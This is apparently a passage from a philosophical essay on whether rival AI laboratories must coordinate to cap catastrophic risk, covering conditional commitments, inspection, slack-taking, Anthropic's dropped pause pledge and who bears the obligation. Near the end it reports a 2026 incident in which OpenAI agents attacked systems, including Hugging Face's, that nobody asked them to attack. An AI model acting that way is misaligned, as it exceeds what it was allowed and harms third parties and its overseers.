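Suppose the limit were 0.3% instead of 0.4%, and the agreement took effect as soon as any four had signed. If the fifth carried on at 0.8%, the total would be 1 − 0.997⁴ × 0.992, which is still just under 2%. If all five signed, it would be about 1.5%. The agreement would be more likely to survive a refusal, but each laboratory might now hope to be the one that stays out.

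Signing first has some drawbacks under either version. A laboratory shows its rivals what it would accept, and it may need legal advice before it discusses limits with competitors. A rival that expects the agreement to succeed could also rush out a risky system before the last signature. The terms could discourage this by counting any risk added after the date of the first proposal.

Conditional commitments also face a moral objection. A factory that offers to stop poisoning a river if the other factories stop is setting conditions on something it already has a duty to do. A conditional commitment is therefore appropriate only for cuts beyond those a laboratory must make anyway. The example allows for such cuts because it assumes that each company's share would be acceptable by itself.

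### Checking that everyone keeps the promise

Once all the laboratories have signed, each is again tempted to break the agreement, because a laboratory that secretly continues at 0.8% can gain 12 while its rival complies.

Quick detection would change this. Suppose the figures in the game cover five years and build up evenly, and an inspector exposes any cheating after six months, after which both laboratories carry on. The cheat then gains a tenth of 12, or 1.2, whereas a lasting agreement would have given it 10. The honest laboratory loses 0.5 instead of 5. Keeping the promise is now the better choice if the laboratory thinks there is more than about a 5% chance that its rival will keep it too.

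So inspection doesn't have to prevent all cheating, as long as it finds cheating early. But this depends on the benefits of cheating building up steadily. If AI advanced so fast that a six-month lead settled the race, a laboratory that cheated would already have won by the time it was caught. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that rapid progress would give companies fewer chances to respond to cheating or reward good behaviour. The duty to start coordination is therefore more urgent for a laboratory that expects fast progress.

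Deciding what an inspector should check is harder. Nobody can directly measure a 0.4% chance of catastrophe, so the agreement would need to replace it with things people can observe, such as which systems a company has released, which tests it ran first and which safeguards were in place. Most companies would have to write more precise rules before an inspector could apply them. Stelling and colleagues found in 2025 that many safety policies rely on undefined words like "severe".

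The nuclear and chemical industries in the United States have tried to police themselves. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects plants and spreads good practice among them. Askell and colleagues report that people generally consider it more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. One possible reason is that a government regulator monitors the nuclear programme and can impose real penalties. If self-regulation in AI also works better with government oversight, inspectors appointed by the laboratories may not be enough.

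A laboratory that offers to let inspectors in before anyone asks also makes it harder for its rivals to refuse to coordinate on the grounds that they cannot check whether others are complying. Some governments have resisted strict rules on autonomous weapons for that reason.

Before inspections begin, other developers have only the laboratory's word that it will coordinate. In an abstract in University College Dublin's collection, Brian Carey discusses whether to believe people who say they are willing to organize. Others may doubt a statement that demands little of the speaker, but few people will make one that demands a lot. Carey recommends believing even statements that demand little, unless there is a reason not to. People mostly gain from a false promise when many others are sincere, and in that case a given person is probably sincere too.

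Carey's advice works better for a mass movement than for five companies. One insincere laboratory would be a fifth of the group, and it could gain a great deal if the other four slowed down. The advice is still good enough for deciding whether to hold a meeting, where a mistake would do little harm, but not for deciding whether to cut back.

### Who should go first

In *Duties and Poverty*, Collins distinguishes three relations that can give an agent a duty to help: having contributed to the problem, having benefited from someone else's wrong, and being able to relieve a very bad situation. Judging by contribution, the laboratory adding the most risk should probably move first. Judging by ability, it should probably be the laboratory that the others are most likely to listen to. Benefit is less useful here because it isn't clear that any laboratory has profited from another's wrongdoing.

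In the example, the five laboratories each contribute 0.8%, so the size of their contributions can't be used to choose which one must go first. Real laboratories probably contribute different amounts, but nobody knows how much each one contributes. A rule that the largest contributor must go first would let every company wait until someone had measured the shares.

There is a good case that the company with the most advanced systems should start coordination. Askell and colleagues expect companies to take more risks when a competitor is close behind, so a company that is well ahead can be more careful. Its offer is also easier to believe. When a company in fourth place suggests that everyone slow down, the others may suspect that it only wants time to catch up. The leader doesn't have that motive, although it might want to preserve its lead.

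The most trusted laboratory may have a better chance of getting a reply. But customers, governments and competitors may each trust a different company, and the competitors have to sign any agreement.

The simplest rule is that whoever sees the need should act. On its own, this would reward a laboratory for not looking, so the rule must also cover laboratories that would have seen the need with reasonable effort. It then applies to all five, and none can excuse itself by pointing to another that was better placed.

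This is not unfair, because a conditional commitment burdens the first signatory little more than the last. For the same reason, the laboratories don't need to settle who ought to go first before one of them does. The leader and the most trusted company have the least excuse for silence, because their offers would probably be the most influential. The size of each contribution matters more later, when the laboratories decide how much each should cut.

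### Whether a duty to try is too weak

A critic might object that this requires very little of companies that are endangering the world. A laboratory could publish an estimate, send four letters, attend some meetings and claim to have done its duty, while the total risk stayed at 3.9%.

That laboratory would not fulfil its duty by making only a token effort. Kahn points out that nobody can fully specify a coordination duty in advance, because the agent has to adjust to what the others do. If a rival rejects the terms, the laboratory should find out why and offer something else. One way to judge its effort is to compare it with the effort it makes to win a major commercial deal. The laboratory isn't trying very hard if it sends its chief executive to negotiate a contract but a junior employee to discuss catastrophic risk.

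Kahn also sees an advantage in a duty to take steps rather than achieve results, because an agent is then not judged by an outcome it could not produce alone. If four laboratories did everything they could and the fifth refused, it would be unfair to say that all five had failed in the same way.

A duty to try would be too weak on its own. Kahn writes about what she calls essentially aggregative harm, where the combined result of many actions is worse than the sum of the wrongs attributable to each one. She thinks coordination is usually the best long-term answer, but that it may come too late. When serious harm is close, people also have a duty of restraint, which is a duty to avoid actions likely to contribute to the harm if enough restraint could still prevent it. Strong opposing reasons can outweigh this duty, and it ends once a fair and effective institution is in place. People must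 then follow the institution's rules and make sure it does its job.

This means that a laboratory shouldn't carry on as usual just because it is negotiating. It should consider delaying its riskiest release during the talks, especially if the delay would do it little harm or a rival might do the same.

The conditional commitment also means that trying to coordinate is enough only until the fifth signature. Before then, a laboratory can say that it has made a fair offer and is waiting for an answer. Afterwards, it has promised to stay within 0.4%, and continuing at 0.8% breaks that promise, however sincerely it took part in the talks.

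## What a laboratory owes when the others will not cooperate

Some laboratories may refuse even a fair offer. A company willing to cut its risk might then decide to carry on as before, believing that cutting alone would achieve little or might even make the world less safe. It could be right, but every other laboratory may be reasoning the same way.

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, describes two people, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button they can push or leave alone. If both push, the outcome has a value of 10. If neither pushes, the value is 6, and if only one pushes, it is 0. Neither can influence the other's choice.

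If neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, each has done the best thing possible given what the other did, because pushing alone would have reduced the value from 6 to 0. But together they have produced 6 when they could have produced 10.

This could also happen to two laboratories deciding whether to delay their next systems for a year of safety work. Suppose that if only one delays, the other takes its customers and sets the pace for the industry, and that this is the worst result for the public.

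| | Second laboratory delays | Second laboratory carries on |
|---|---|---|
| First laboratory delays | 10 | 0 |
| First laboratory carries on | 0 | 6 |

In the game that Askell and colleagues describe, each company is tempted to exploit the other's restraint. Here the figures measure what is good for everyone, so even two laboratories that cared only about the public could both carry on, and each could truthfully say that if it had delayed alone, things would have been worse.

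Regan thinks two moral requirements are equally compelling. Each individual should produce the best results it can in its circumstances, and any group should produce the best results its members can produce together. When both laboratories carry on, each meets the individual requirement, but together they fail the group requirement.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that two sensible, well-meaning people who understood such a situation would both choose the better plan. Regan agrees that they obviously should, but thinks this conclusion comes from common sense. As in Hi-Lo, it doesn't follow from a rule that tells each person only to make the best response to the other's choice.

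A laboratory may also be unsure what the other will do. If it thinks the other will delay with probability *p*, then delaying is worth 10*p* on average and carrying on is worth 6(1 − *p*). Delaying is better whenever *p* is above 37.5%. So with these figures, being unsure of its rival doesn't justify carrying on unless the laboratory thinks the rival is more than 62.5% likely to refuse.

Regan's solution is that each agent should first find out who else is willing and able to cooperate, and then do its part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone else will behave. *Co-operative Utilitarianism* applies this to a case where Poof has already decided not to push. Whiff should establish that Poof is not available to cooperate and then not push either, because that is the best option left.

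Regan argues at length that this idea is sound. One critic dismissed an earlier version as circular or self-contradictory, and it can look that way because Whiff's willingness may depend on Poof's and vice versa. In practice, the idea means that a laboratory that can talk to its rival may sometimes carry on because its rival is going to, but only if it is willing to delay and has checked whether the rival is willing too.

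### Doubt and readiness

Sean Aas asks in *Distributing Collective Obligation* what members owe when their group ought to act but some of them may not do their parts. Members can't always be obliged to do their parts regardless of what the others do. A tow-truck driver shouldn't hitch up a car if the company's owner hasn't provided anywhere to take it. But if members had to act only when the others were acting, a company full of lazy staff would never have to tow anything, because the others' laziness would excuse each employee.

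Lawford-Smith once proposed that each member must either do its part or reasonably believe that too few others will do theirs. Aas tests this proposal with the example of the Roman emperor Caligula's bodyguards. Only the guards can remove him, but none can do it alone, and surveillance prevents them from plotting. A failed attempt would have horrible consequences for whoever started it. Each guard thinks the others are decent people who might join in, but cannot be sure.

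Aas thinks no guard has to strike first in these conditions. But none of them can reasonably believe that the others would not help, so under Lawford-Smith's proposal they would all be wrong to hold back. Aas concludes that reasonable doubt about whether the others will help can be enough to excuse a guard from striking first, even if the guard does not believe they will refuse.

In another version, some of the guards would lose their nerve if an attempt began. They share their braver colleagues' doubts, but this doesn't excuse them, because they would do nothing even if they had no doubts. So a member who doesn't act is excused only if it reasonably doubts that enough others will act and is ready to do its part if they will. Goodin reaches a similar conclusion in *Excused by the unwillingness of others?*. Other people's unwillingness can excuse someone who is genuinely willing, but people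 who are all unwilling cannot excuse each other.

How much assurance a laboratory needs that others will cooperate depends on what would happen if it acted and they did not. A guard might reasonably want to be nearly certain that the others will join in before drawing a sword. Similarly, a laboratory could ask for a lot of assurance before stopping all its work, but it needs hardly any before proposing a meeting.

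Aas also uses readiness to defend obligations of unorganized groups. Suppose the strangers on a beach, who could save a swimmer only by forming a human chain, talk frantically about how to do it but don't find a way in time. It seems right to say that they tried to save the swimmer. But no single person tried to do that, because each knew it was impossible alone and was only trying to help. Aas concludes that the group tried, and that this required only that each person act on a willingness to help if the others would. If such an attempt would probably succeed, the group is able to act, and anything that can act is an agent.

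Blomberg and Petersson (2020) likewise suggest, against Lawford-Smith, that several agents can try to do something together if each tries to do its part. This is a weaker answer to Collins, whose objection is about deciding rather than ability.

Aas has a further argument against Collins, who would say that the beachgoers did wrong by failing to organize. If they were all too lazy to respond, trying to organize the others would have achieved nothing, so it is hard to see how each could have had a duty to try. Collins can reply that her success condition concerns what the members could achieve if they took part, however lazy they actually are. Neither the objection nor the reply seems decisive, and both philosophers would criticize everyone on the beach.

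Aas's account is more useful as a way of testing whether a particular group has an obligation. It comes down to three questions:

- **Can enough members become ready to act with the others?** On the beach, the answer is no if too few people can swim. The laboratories can, since each has a board that could adopt such a policy.
- **Do they have good enough reason to be ready, given their other duties?** Sharks in the water might excuse the beachgoers. In the example of the five laboratories, halving risk is a reasonable thing to ask of each company if the others do it too.
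- **If they were all ready, would the group be likely enough to act?** Willing beachgoers might fail because they had no common language. Willing laboratories would probably succeed in the example, but the answer is less certain in reality, especially if the group has to include developers in China.

### How a company can show that it is ready

Almost any company can say it would slow down if the others did. If it expects them to refuse, it loses nothing by saying so. Aas's idea of readiness is more demanding, because someone who is ready will act if the condition is met and they are able to.

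A laboratory's readiness to slow down depends partly on whether it has prepared to do so. A soldier who would fire on command is still ready if his gun jams, but he has a weaker claim to readiness if he never cleaned it. A laboratory could similarly neglect its preparations by promising its investors so much growth that it could not afford to slow down when the time came. A serious laboratory would already have worked out which projects would stop, who would give the order and how it would pay its staff in the meantime.

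Readiness also includes accepting whatever means the joint action requires. In Aas's example, a customer who orders a meal knowing that the restaurant takes only cash has to be willing to pay in cash. If the laboratories can trust a joint limit only when outsiders inspect them, a laboratory that would never let inspectors in isn't ready to join, whatever it has announced.

The same goes for removing obstacles to communication. Aas applies this to Lawford-Smith's example of the German army under Hitler. If an old-fashioned sense of honour kept officers from deceiving the secret police, and so from plotting, they should have given it up, provided that was not too much to ask. Laboratories may similarly have to give up some commercial secrecy.

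The best evidence that a company will keep a conditional promise would be that it had kept one before. If it had promised to delay a system when a rival delayed a similar one, and then did so, it would be reasonable to believe its next promise. Without such a record, outsiders have to judge the company by its preparations, whether its conditions are clear enough for someone else to check, and how it responds to offers from others.

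Aas, following Goodin, notes that a group whose members all sincerely say "I will if you will" may still fail to act, because each could wait for another to act first. A conditional commitment avoids this by taking effect once everyone has signed.

### Taking up the slack

Suppose four of the five laboratories each cut their risk from 0.8% to 0.4%, but the fifth refuses and stays at 0.8%. The total risk is then 2.4%, but the four could still get it under the 2% ceiling by cutting further.

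| Laboratories that stay at 0.8% | Limit each of the others must meet | How much each must cut its original risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40% | 50% |
| One | 0.30% | 62% |
| Two | 0.14% | 83% |
| Three | None is low enough | The total is 2.4% even if the other two stop |

Regan's two steps suggest that the four should go to 0.3%, because they are the ones willing to cooperate and this plan meets the ceiling given what the fifth is doing. But the four have already done what would have been enough if everyone had done it, and they could fairly ask why a rival's refusal should increase their burden.

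Murphy (1993), in *The demands of beneficence*, argues that a principle of beneficence, meaning a duty to do good, should not demand more of people as they expect others to comply less. Under this "Compliance Condition", each person has to do only as much as would be required if everyone did their part, so the four laboratories could stop at 0.4%.

Philosophers have mostly argued about this in connection with global poverty. *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* (Finley 2023) explains that Peter Singer and Peter Unger think people have stringent duties to do more when others do less, while Murphy, David Miller and others think this is unfair to conscientious people. Finley accepts part of each position, and argues that people do have to take up the slack. But those who don't do their share wrong the people they failed to help, and also wrong those who step in, by shifting a burden onto them.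 Finley calls this second wrong "burden dumping".

This seems the better view for AI, partly because the laboratories are helping to create the danger, unlike bystanders deciding how much to give. People who create a danger have to take account of the danger that is already there. Suppose a bridge can hold 20 tonnes and two lorry drivers have each agreed to bring no more than 10. If one is already on the bridge with 14, the other can't justify driving onto it with 10 by claiming to have kept to a fair share.

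The size of the harm supports the same conclusion. Going from 0.4% to 0.3% would cut the total by nearly 0.4 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, that would save about 30 million lives on average. Häggström is unsure how far to trust such calculations, but even a small fraction of that would outweigh a good deal of unfairness between companies. The people in danger haven't done anything wrong either, and they have more to lose than the four laboratories do.

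Each of the four should judge its extra cut by the difference it makes, not by its share of the credit, even though the cut is only 0.1 points. Regan gives an example in which a benefit worth 50 units requires sixty people. Fifty-nine are already taking part, and the last could produce 1 unit by doing something else. If she counted only a sixtieth of the benefit, which is less than 1 unit, she would stay away and everyone would lose the 50. The fourth laboratory is in a similar position with respect to the ceiling if the other three have already cut to 0.3%.

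This duty has limits. If two laboratories refused, the other three would have to cut their risk by 83%, which might mean closing most of their business. At some point that becomes too much to ask, or leaves the laboratories too weak to influence anyone. It may also be unwise for laboratories to announce in advance that they will make up for any refusal, because this gives each one a reason to refuse. If one does refuse, the other four can cut further while publicly objecting and asking governments to make the fifth do its share.

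### Whether restraint backfires

Extra cuts help only if the fifth laboratory's risk does not rise. If the four lose customers to it and its risk rises from 0.8% to 1.2%, their extra cuts achieve nothing. Some people think that restraint by one company would usually fail in this way, and that a careful laboratory should therefore keep competing.

Whether this is true depends on how much the others' risk would rise. In the example, if one laboratory halves its risk, the total falls unless the other four respond by raising theirs from 0.8% to about 0.9% each. If the laboratory stops altogether, the others would have to raise theirs to about 1% each to offset this. That is the limit in their own rules, so if they obeyed those rules, stopping could hardly make the total worse.

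Real companies might not keep to such limits, and a company that stopped could also lose its ability to do safety research or persuade governments, so the argument for continuing can't be dismissed. But it needs evidence that rivals would gain ground, that they would be less careful, and that their gains would add more danger than stopping would remove. It also justifies only as much speed as a careful company needs to stay relevant, not an attempt to build every new capability first.

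The laboratory also has to be right that it is more careful than its rivals. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described its staff as "locked in a race to get there first", according to Fortune (2026). Coxon said they were acting on the theory that no rival would behave as responsibly. Staff at several laboratories could believe this about their employer, but it can be true of at most one. A company that relies on the claim should let outsiders compare its safety measures with its competitors'.

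In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026), is unsure whether it is right to build a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely, but he is confident that anyone who does so has an even greater responsibility to "change the circumstances". This is close to what Aas requires. A laboratory that carries on because its rivals won't stop should be working hard to make a joint stop possible.

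### Anthropic's dropped commitment

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, set out safeguards the company would need as its systems became more capable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that contains no such unilateral commitment.

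Anthropic explains the change in the new policy as a response to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company adds that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reports a blunter remark from an executive, who said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

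Anthropic (2026) gives three further reasons in the post that announced the change:

- **Ambiguous tests.** The company often could not tell whether a model had passed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that the risk was high, so it was weak evidence for asking other companies to act.
- **Slow governments.** Policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.
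- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** Some of the strongest security measures might be impossible without help from others, including governments.

Anthropic could have made its future requirements easier to meet, but thought that would defeat their purpose. It is candid about its reasons. The last is a good reason not to promise a particular safeguard but a weaker reason to drop the promise to pause, because a company that can't make a system safe can still decline to build it. Only the backfire argument gives the company a reason to build it anyway.

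On Aas's test, Anthropic needs both reasonable doubt and readiness. It has some grounds for doubt, since it could not count on its competitors to pause. But it reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of the first version of its own, so its rivals have followed its example before.

The evidence of readiness is mixed. In the new policy, Anthropic commits to delaying its most capable systems if it has a significant lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also commits to delaying them if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a system can make that argument and Anthropic has not yet matched their safety measures. It promises a significant effort to adopt any major improvement that a competitor has made at comparable cost, though not necessarily to delay while it does so. In April 2026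 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

These undertakings are more specific than a statement of goodwill, but both depend on conditions that Anthropic judges for itself. The duty to match competitors lapses if even one of them is careless, and the duty that comes with a lead ends when Anthropic no longer thinks it has one. In a close race, Anthropic might have neither duty. If every laboratory promised only to match competitors that already had strong safeguards, each could wait for the others to act first. An offer to accept a common limit as soon as the others signed would be better evidence of readiness to cooperate.

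Dropping the commitment also affected what other companies could reasonably expect. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. If competitors draw the same conclusion, they have more reason to doubt Anthropic's next offer and a better excuse for not acting themselves.

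In November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of racing to build AI that can improve itself, even as Anthropic warns that such AI could escape human control. The signatories include Christopher Kutz, whose account of collective action Wringe uses against the agency argument. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 signatories.

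Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that CAIS accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, of dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

The dropped commitment doesn't prove much by itself on Aas's test, because a company can refuse to pause alone and still be ready to pause with others. The signatories also accuse Anthropic of weakening its pledges "quietly", but that describes the February change poorly, since the company published its reasons the same day. The other two charges would matter more if they are true. A company that sells its shares on the promise of self-improving AI makes it harder for itself to stop. A company that lobbies against safety laws makes it less likely that its rivals will have to stop, and then gives the fact that they can continue as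 its reason for continuing.

The critics' case is also incomplete. They acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but they direct the statement at Anthropic and propose no terms on which all the companies could slow down. It's reasonable to hold a company to its own claims about safety, but a rival that never promised to pause gets no credit for that and would have to pass the same test.

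### An excuse for everyone

An obligation shared by five companies is worrying because each may use the other four's failure to cooperate as an excuse, leaving the total risk at 3.9%.

If none of the five laboratories is ready to cut, Goodin's answer is enough, and none has an excuse. The case is harder when all five would cut if the others did, but each doubts that the others would. On Aas's account, all of Caligula's guards could be blameless in this position while the emperor stayed in power. But the laboratories, unlike the guards, can talk to each other. If a company could settle its doubts by making an offer and chooses not to, those doubts are not a reasonable excuse.

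When one laboratory actually refuses, the others have a better excuse, but a limited one. Blomberg and Petersson imagine two people who could save two children together, until one refuses because he doesn't want his clothes to smell of smoke. They think his refusal cancels the other person's duty to contribute, but not the obligation the two have together. In their example, one person's contribution is useless without the other's. The four willing laboratories can still reduce the risk by themselves, so the refusal excuses them only from steps that it makes pointless or harmful.

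A rival's refusal to cooperate can stop being a valid excuse, because a rival that refused in January might agree in June, after an accident, a change of leadership or a new law. A laboratory that blames its rivals for its own lack of restraint should therefore be able to show what it offered them, how they answered and when it last asked.

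## Which companies the obligation falls on

A laboratory that owes its rivals an offer has to know who should receive it. This is easy in the five-laboratory example, because five companies create all the risk. It is harder in the real industry, which also includes smaller developers, chip suppliers, investors and governments, and where some of the most capable developers are in China.

### All five, or any three

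Even in the example, it's unclear which group has the obligation. Each of the ten possible trios is a sufficient subset, meaning its members could bring the total under 2% by stopping, even if the other companies continued.

If each trio had an obligation to stop, all ten could comply only if all five laboratories stopped, which is two more than necessary. An obligation on each trio to ensure that the total stays under 2% would be less demanding, since one trio could satisfy all ten obligations by stopping. But if nobody stopped, ten groups would have failed over a single excess risk, and each laboratory would have shared in six of the failures.

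Lawford-Smith would say that no group has the obligation. She thinks it is a mistake to assign an obligation to an uncoordinated group when only some of its members need to act. Each member may hope to be among those not needed, and extra helpers sometimes get in the way. Likewise, if it were enough for three laboratories to stop, a fourth and fifth that also stopped might do more harm than good by withdrawing useful products or leaving the field to someone less careful.

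For those who believe in group or joint obligations, the best answer is probably that all five laboratories share one obligation, which includes choosing which of them stop. Philosophers who assign duties only to individual companies also need to list the companies involved, because each company has to know whose behaviour it should respond to.

### Too many groups

The proliferation objection is that if every set of agents who could jointly prevent a harm has an obligation to prevent it, there are absurdly many such obligations. Sixteen sets of laboratories could meet the ceiling: ten sets of three, five sets of four, and the full set of five. If we add ten bakeries, any of the sixteen sets combined with any selection of bakeries could also meet the ceiling, because the laboratories could stop while the bakeries kept baking. That would make 16 × 2¹⁰, or 16,384, sets with an obligation to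 limit the risk from AI.

One way to exclude the bakeries is to count only sets that would fall short if any member dropped out. This leaves the ten trios. A company then belongs to the obligated group if it is in at least one of these sets, as all five laboratories are.

This rule also gives sensible results for small developers. A single start-up that added a 0.01% risk would never be needed, so it would not belong to the group. But if there were a hundred such start-ups, some could be needed. If three of the five laboratories stopped, the total risk would still be about 2.6%, and 59 of the start-ups would have to stop as well. If a fourth laboratory stopped, none of the start-ups would have to.

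But the rule still includes some odd groups. Enough engineers could walk out of three laboratories, enough customers could cancel their subscriptions, or the laboratories' electricity suppliers could cut them off. Philosophers can reply in several ways.

Salience, or how much a company stands out, is a poor basis for the obligation, because a company could escape it by keeping quiet about its work. The leading laboratories do stand out, though, and this helps them find each other.

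The obligation might fall on those who create the risk. This would exclude most customers and electricity companies, or at least make them much weaker candidates. Lawford-Smith warns against assuming too quickly that whoever causes a harm is responsible for it, because when a single person causes harm, we also ask whether they intended it or could have foreseen it. The laboratories are easier to hold responsible than most people who contribute to climate change, who make no noticeable difference individually, because each laboratory adds a substantial risk and knows that it does.

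The obligation might fall on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm, meaning whoever can do so most easily and reliably. This explains why it makes more sense to approach a fourth laboratory than 59 start-ups. Lawford-Smith mentions being best placed as another possible basis for a group's obligation, but she rejects it for uncoordinated groups because they have no control over what they do.

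Another option is to accept that many groups are obligated. In *Distributing Collective Obligation*, Aas says that who counts as a "beachgoer" in the drowning case depends on whose willingness to help might make a difference. He thinks many loosely organized groups probably have obligations, perhaps even the people of the world at large. On his account, the members mainly have to be ready to act if enough others will, so an electricity company could be ready to help enforce a lawful limit on AI without having to cut off a laboratory immediately.

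Contributing to the risk seems to be the best basis for deciding which companies must reduce it, and being well placed to help seems to be the best basis for deciding which others must help. A company can meet one criterion without meeting the other.

### Three tests of membership

A company or government might share the obligation because it adds to the risk, can reduce it, or knows about it. These three tests would include different companies and governments.

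| | Adds to the risk? | Can reduce it? | Knows about it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US companies | Yes, directly | Yes, by cutting their own | Yes |
| Chinese open-weight developers | Yes, directly | Yes, for future models | Probably |
| Chip suppliers | Indirectly | Yes, by limiting sales | They could easily find out |
| Investors | Indirectly | Large ones can | It varies |
| Governments | Sometimes, by encouraging a race | Yes, by making rules for every company in the country | Increasingly |

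The leading American companies pass all three tests. They can hardly claim they were unaware of the problem. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX (which owns the developer formerly called xAI) all backed slower AI development on the same day in September.

A company also can't exempt itself from the obligation by pointing out that an accident happened at another company. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that every leading company should act as if the incident had been its own, because similar but less severe ones have happened across the industry, including at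 Anthropic.

Several Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. These developers are some months behind the American leaders, but a capability that is dangerous when the leader reaches it will probably still be dangerous a few months later, and may be more so in a model that nobody can recall. A developer that is behind can argue that its model adds little to what already exists, but this argument is weak if the leader's model has safeguards that users can remove from the open model.

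Chip suppliers add to the risk only through what their customers do, but they may have more power over the total risk than any one laboratory. Schwenkenbecher requires that a problem need several agents to solve it before they can have a collective obligation. If a single supplier could bring the total under the ceiling by refusing to sell, this condition would not be met, and the supplier might have an individual duty instead. Real suppliers probably have less power than this, because laboratories already own many chips and could look for another seller.

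Large investors can make their money conditional on safety, while someone with a few shares can do very little. Investors also add to the pressure on companies to grow. According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Anthropic promoted a $30 trillion potential market as it prepared to sell shares to the public. A fund that buys those shares because it expects very fast growth makes it harder for the company to slow down, even if the fund never mentions AI risk.

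Governments may be the best placed of all, because they can make rules for every company in their territory. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, think the American government could already, with little preparation, require its companies to slow down. In the long run, they would prefer to cap each company's risk, as estimated by independent assessors, at a level such as 1% a month. Someone would still have to count the companies and the months, because one company that stayed just within that cap for five years would create a risk of about 45%.

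Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. This is a good objection to letting the laboratories set the limit for everyone else, but they are still obliged to stay within one. They may also have a duty to propose a limit, even if they lack the authority to impose it.

Awareness of the risks works better as a condition for blaming a company than as a test of whether the obligation applies to it, because a company could otherwise avoid the obligation by not looking into the risks.

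### Whom experts hold responsible

The survey of 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also asked who is responsible for addressing each of 24 AI risks. It was a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. The three rounds took place in late 2025.

The experts rated seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). The researchers defined responsibility as a combination of three things:

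- **Obligation:** how far the actor should lead or initiate efforts to address the risk.
- **Capability:** how far it has the necessary skills and resources.
- **Causal influence:** how far it causes or contributes to the harm.

Developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies received the same for most of them. Companies that provide computing power and data, the nearest category to chip suppliers, received comparatively low ratings. Members of the public affected by AI also received low ratings, usually 2 or 3, even though the experts considered them among the most vulnerable. One participant thought governments were even more responsible than companies, because protecting the public is ultimately their job.

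These results support ranking developers and governments highest, but they can't show why, because each actor received a single score for obligation, capability and causal influence together. A government might score 5 because it can regulate, and a developer because it creates the danger. A chip supplier might score low because it knows little about AI safety, even if it could slow the whole industry by selling less.

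Expert opinion is most useful on the factual parts of the question, such as who has the skills to reduce a risk and whose decisions contribute to it. It is much weaker evidence about who has a moral obligation. If the experts had mostly blamed users, that alone would not have given users a duty. In the survey, the experts rated developers as a category, so a score of 5 could mean that each developer has its own obligation or that they share one. Some of the experts may also have worked for organizations with an interest in the answer.

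The ratings have some practical importance because the researchers defined obligation partly as initiating efforts. A developer that waits for someone else to start is therefore doing the opposite of what many experts seem to expect, and it would have trouble claiming that nobody expected it to go first.

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) compared these judgements with companies' public statements. They examined 539 documents from 200 companies: the 100 largest in the world by market value and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. They counted a company as acknowledging a risk if it publicly recognized that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

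Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risks. Companies in the roles that experts considered most responsible for a risk were no more likely than others to acknowledge it. Among general-purpose AI developers, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the danger that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Almost no company acknowledged the risk most closely related to developers' obligation to coordinate, which the researchers call "competitive dynamics" and define as racing to build and deploy AI at the expense of safety.

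The study covers only publicly traded companies, so it leaves out several of the most important developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which were private when the researchers drew the sample. Its results therefore describe the wider industry better than they describe the laboratories that talk most about catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues also accept that a company may manage a risk without mentioning it, or mention it without doing anything. But silence matters more when a risk is shared, because a company can fix a flaw in its own product without telling anyone but can't coordinate with its rivals on a danger it never mentions to them.

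### A member abroad that will not join

The hardest case is a developer in another country that adds to the risk and refuses to cooperate, because the other members' governments have no power over it.

Suppose at least three of the five laboratories must stop to meet the ceiling. If one refuses, any three of the other four could still meet it. If two refuse, all three of the others are needed. If three refuse, the remaining two can't meet the ceiling even by closing. Each refusal therefore makes it clearer who has to act, but also makes the task more demanding, and at some point the others no longer have to make up for the refusals.

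A developer that refuses to do its part still belongs to the group that has the obligation. Otherwise, any member could end its obligation by ignoring it. Under Aas's test, a group can have an obligation even if one member is stubborn, because the test concerns only whether enough members could be ready. Inability is different from unwillingness, however. Aas suggests that some of the powers that failed to stop Germany before the Second World War may have been politically incapable of doing their part, in which case their inaction was very bad but not wrong. A developer whose government forbade it to accept foreign inspectors might have a similar excuse, though it could still reduce its own risk. Wanting to catch up would not excuse a developer's refusal.

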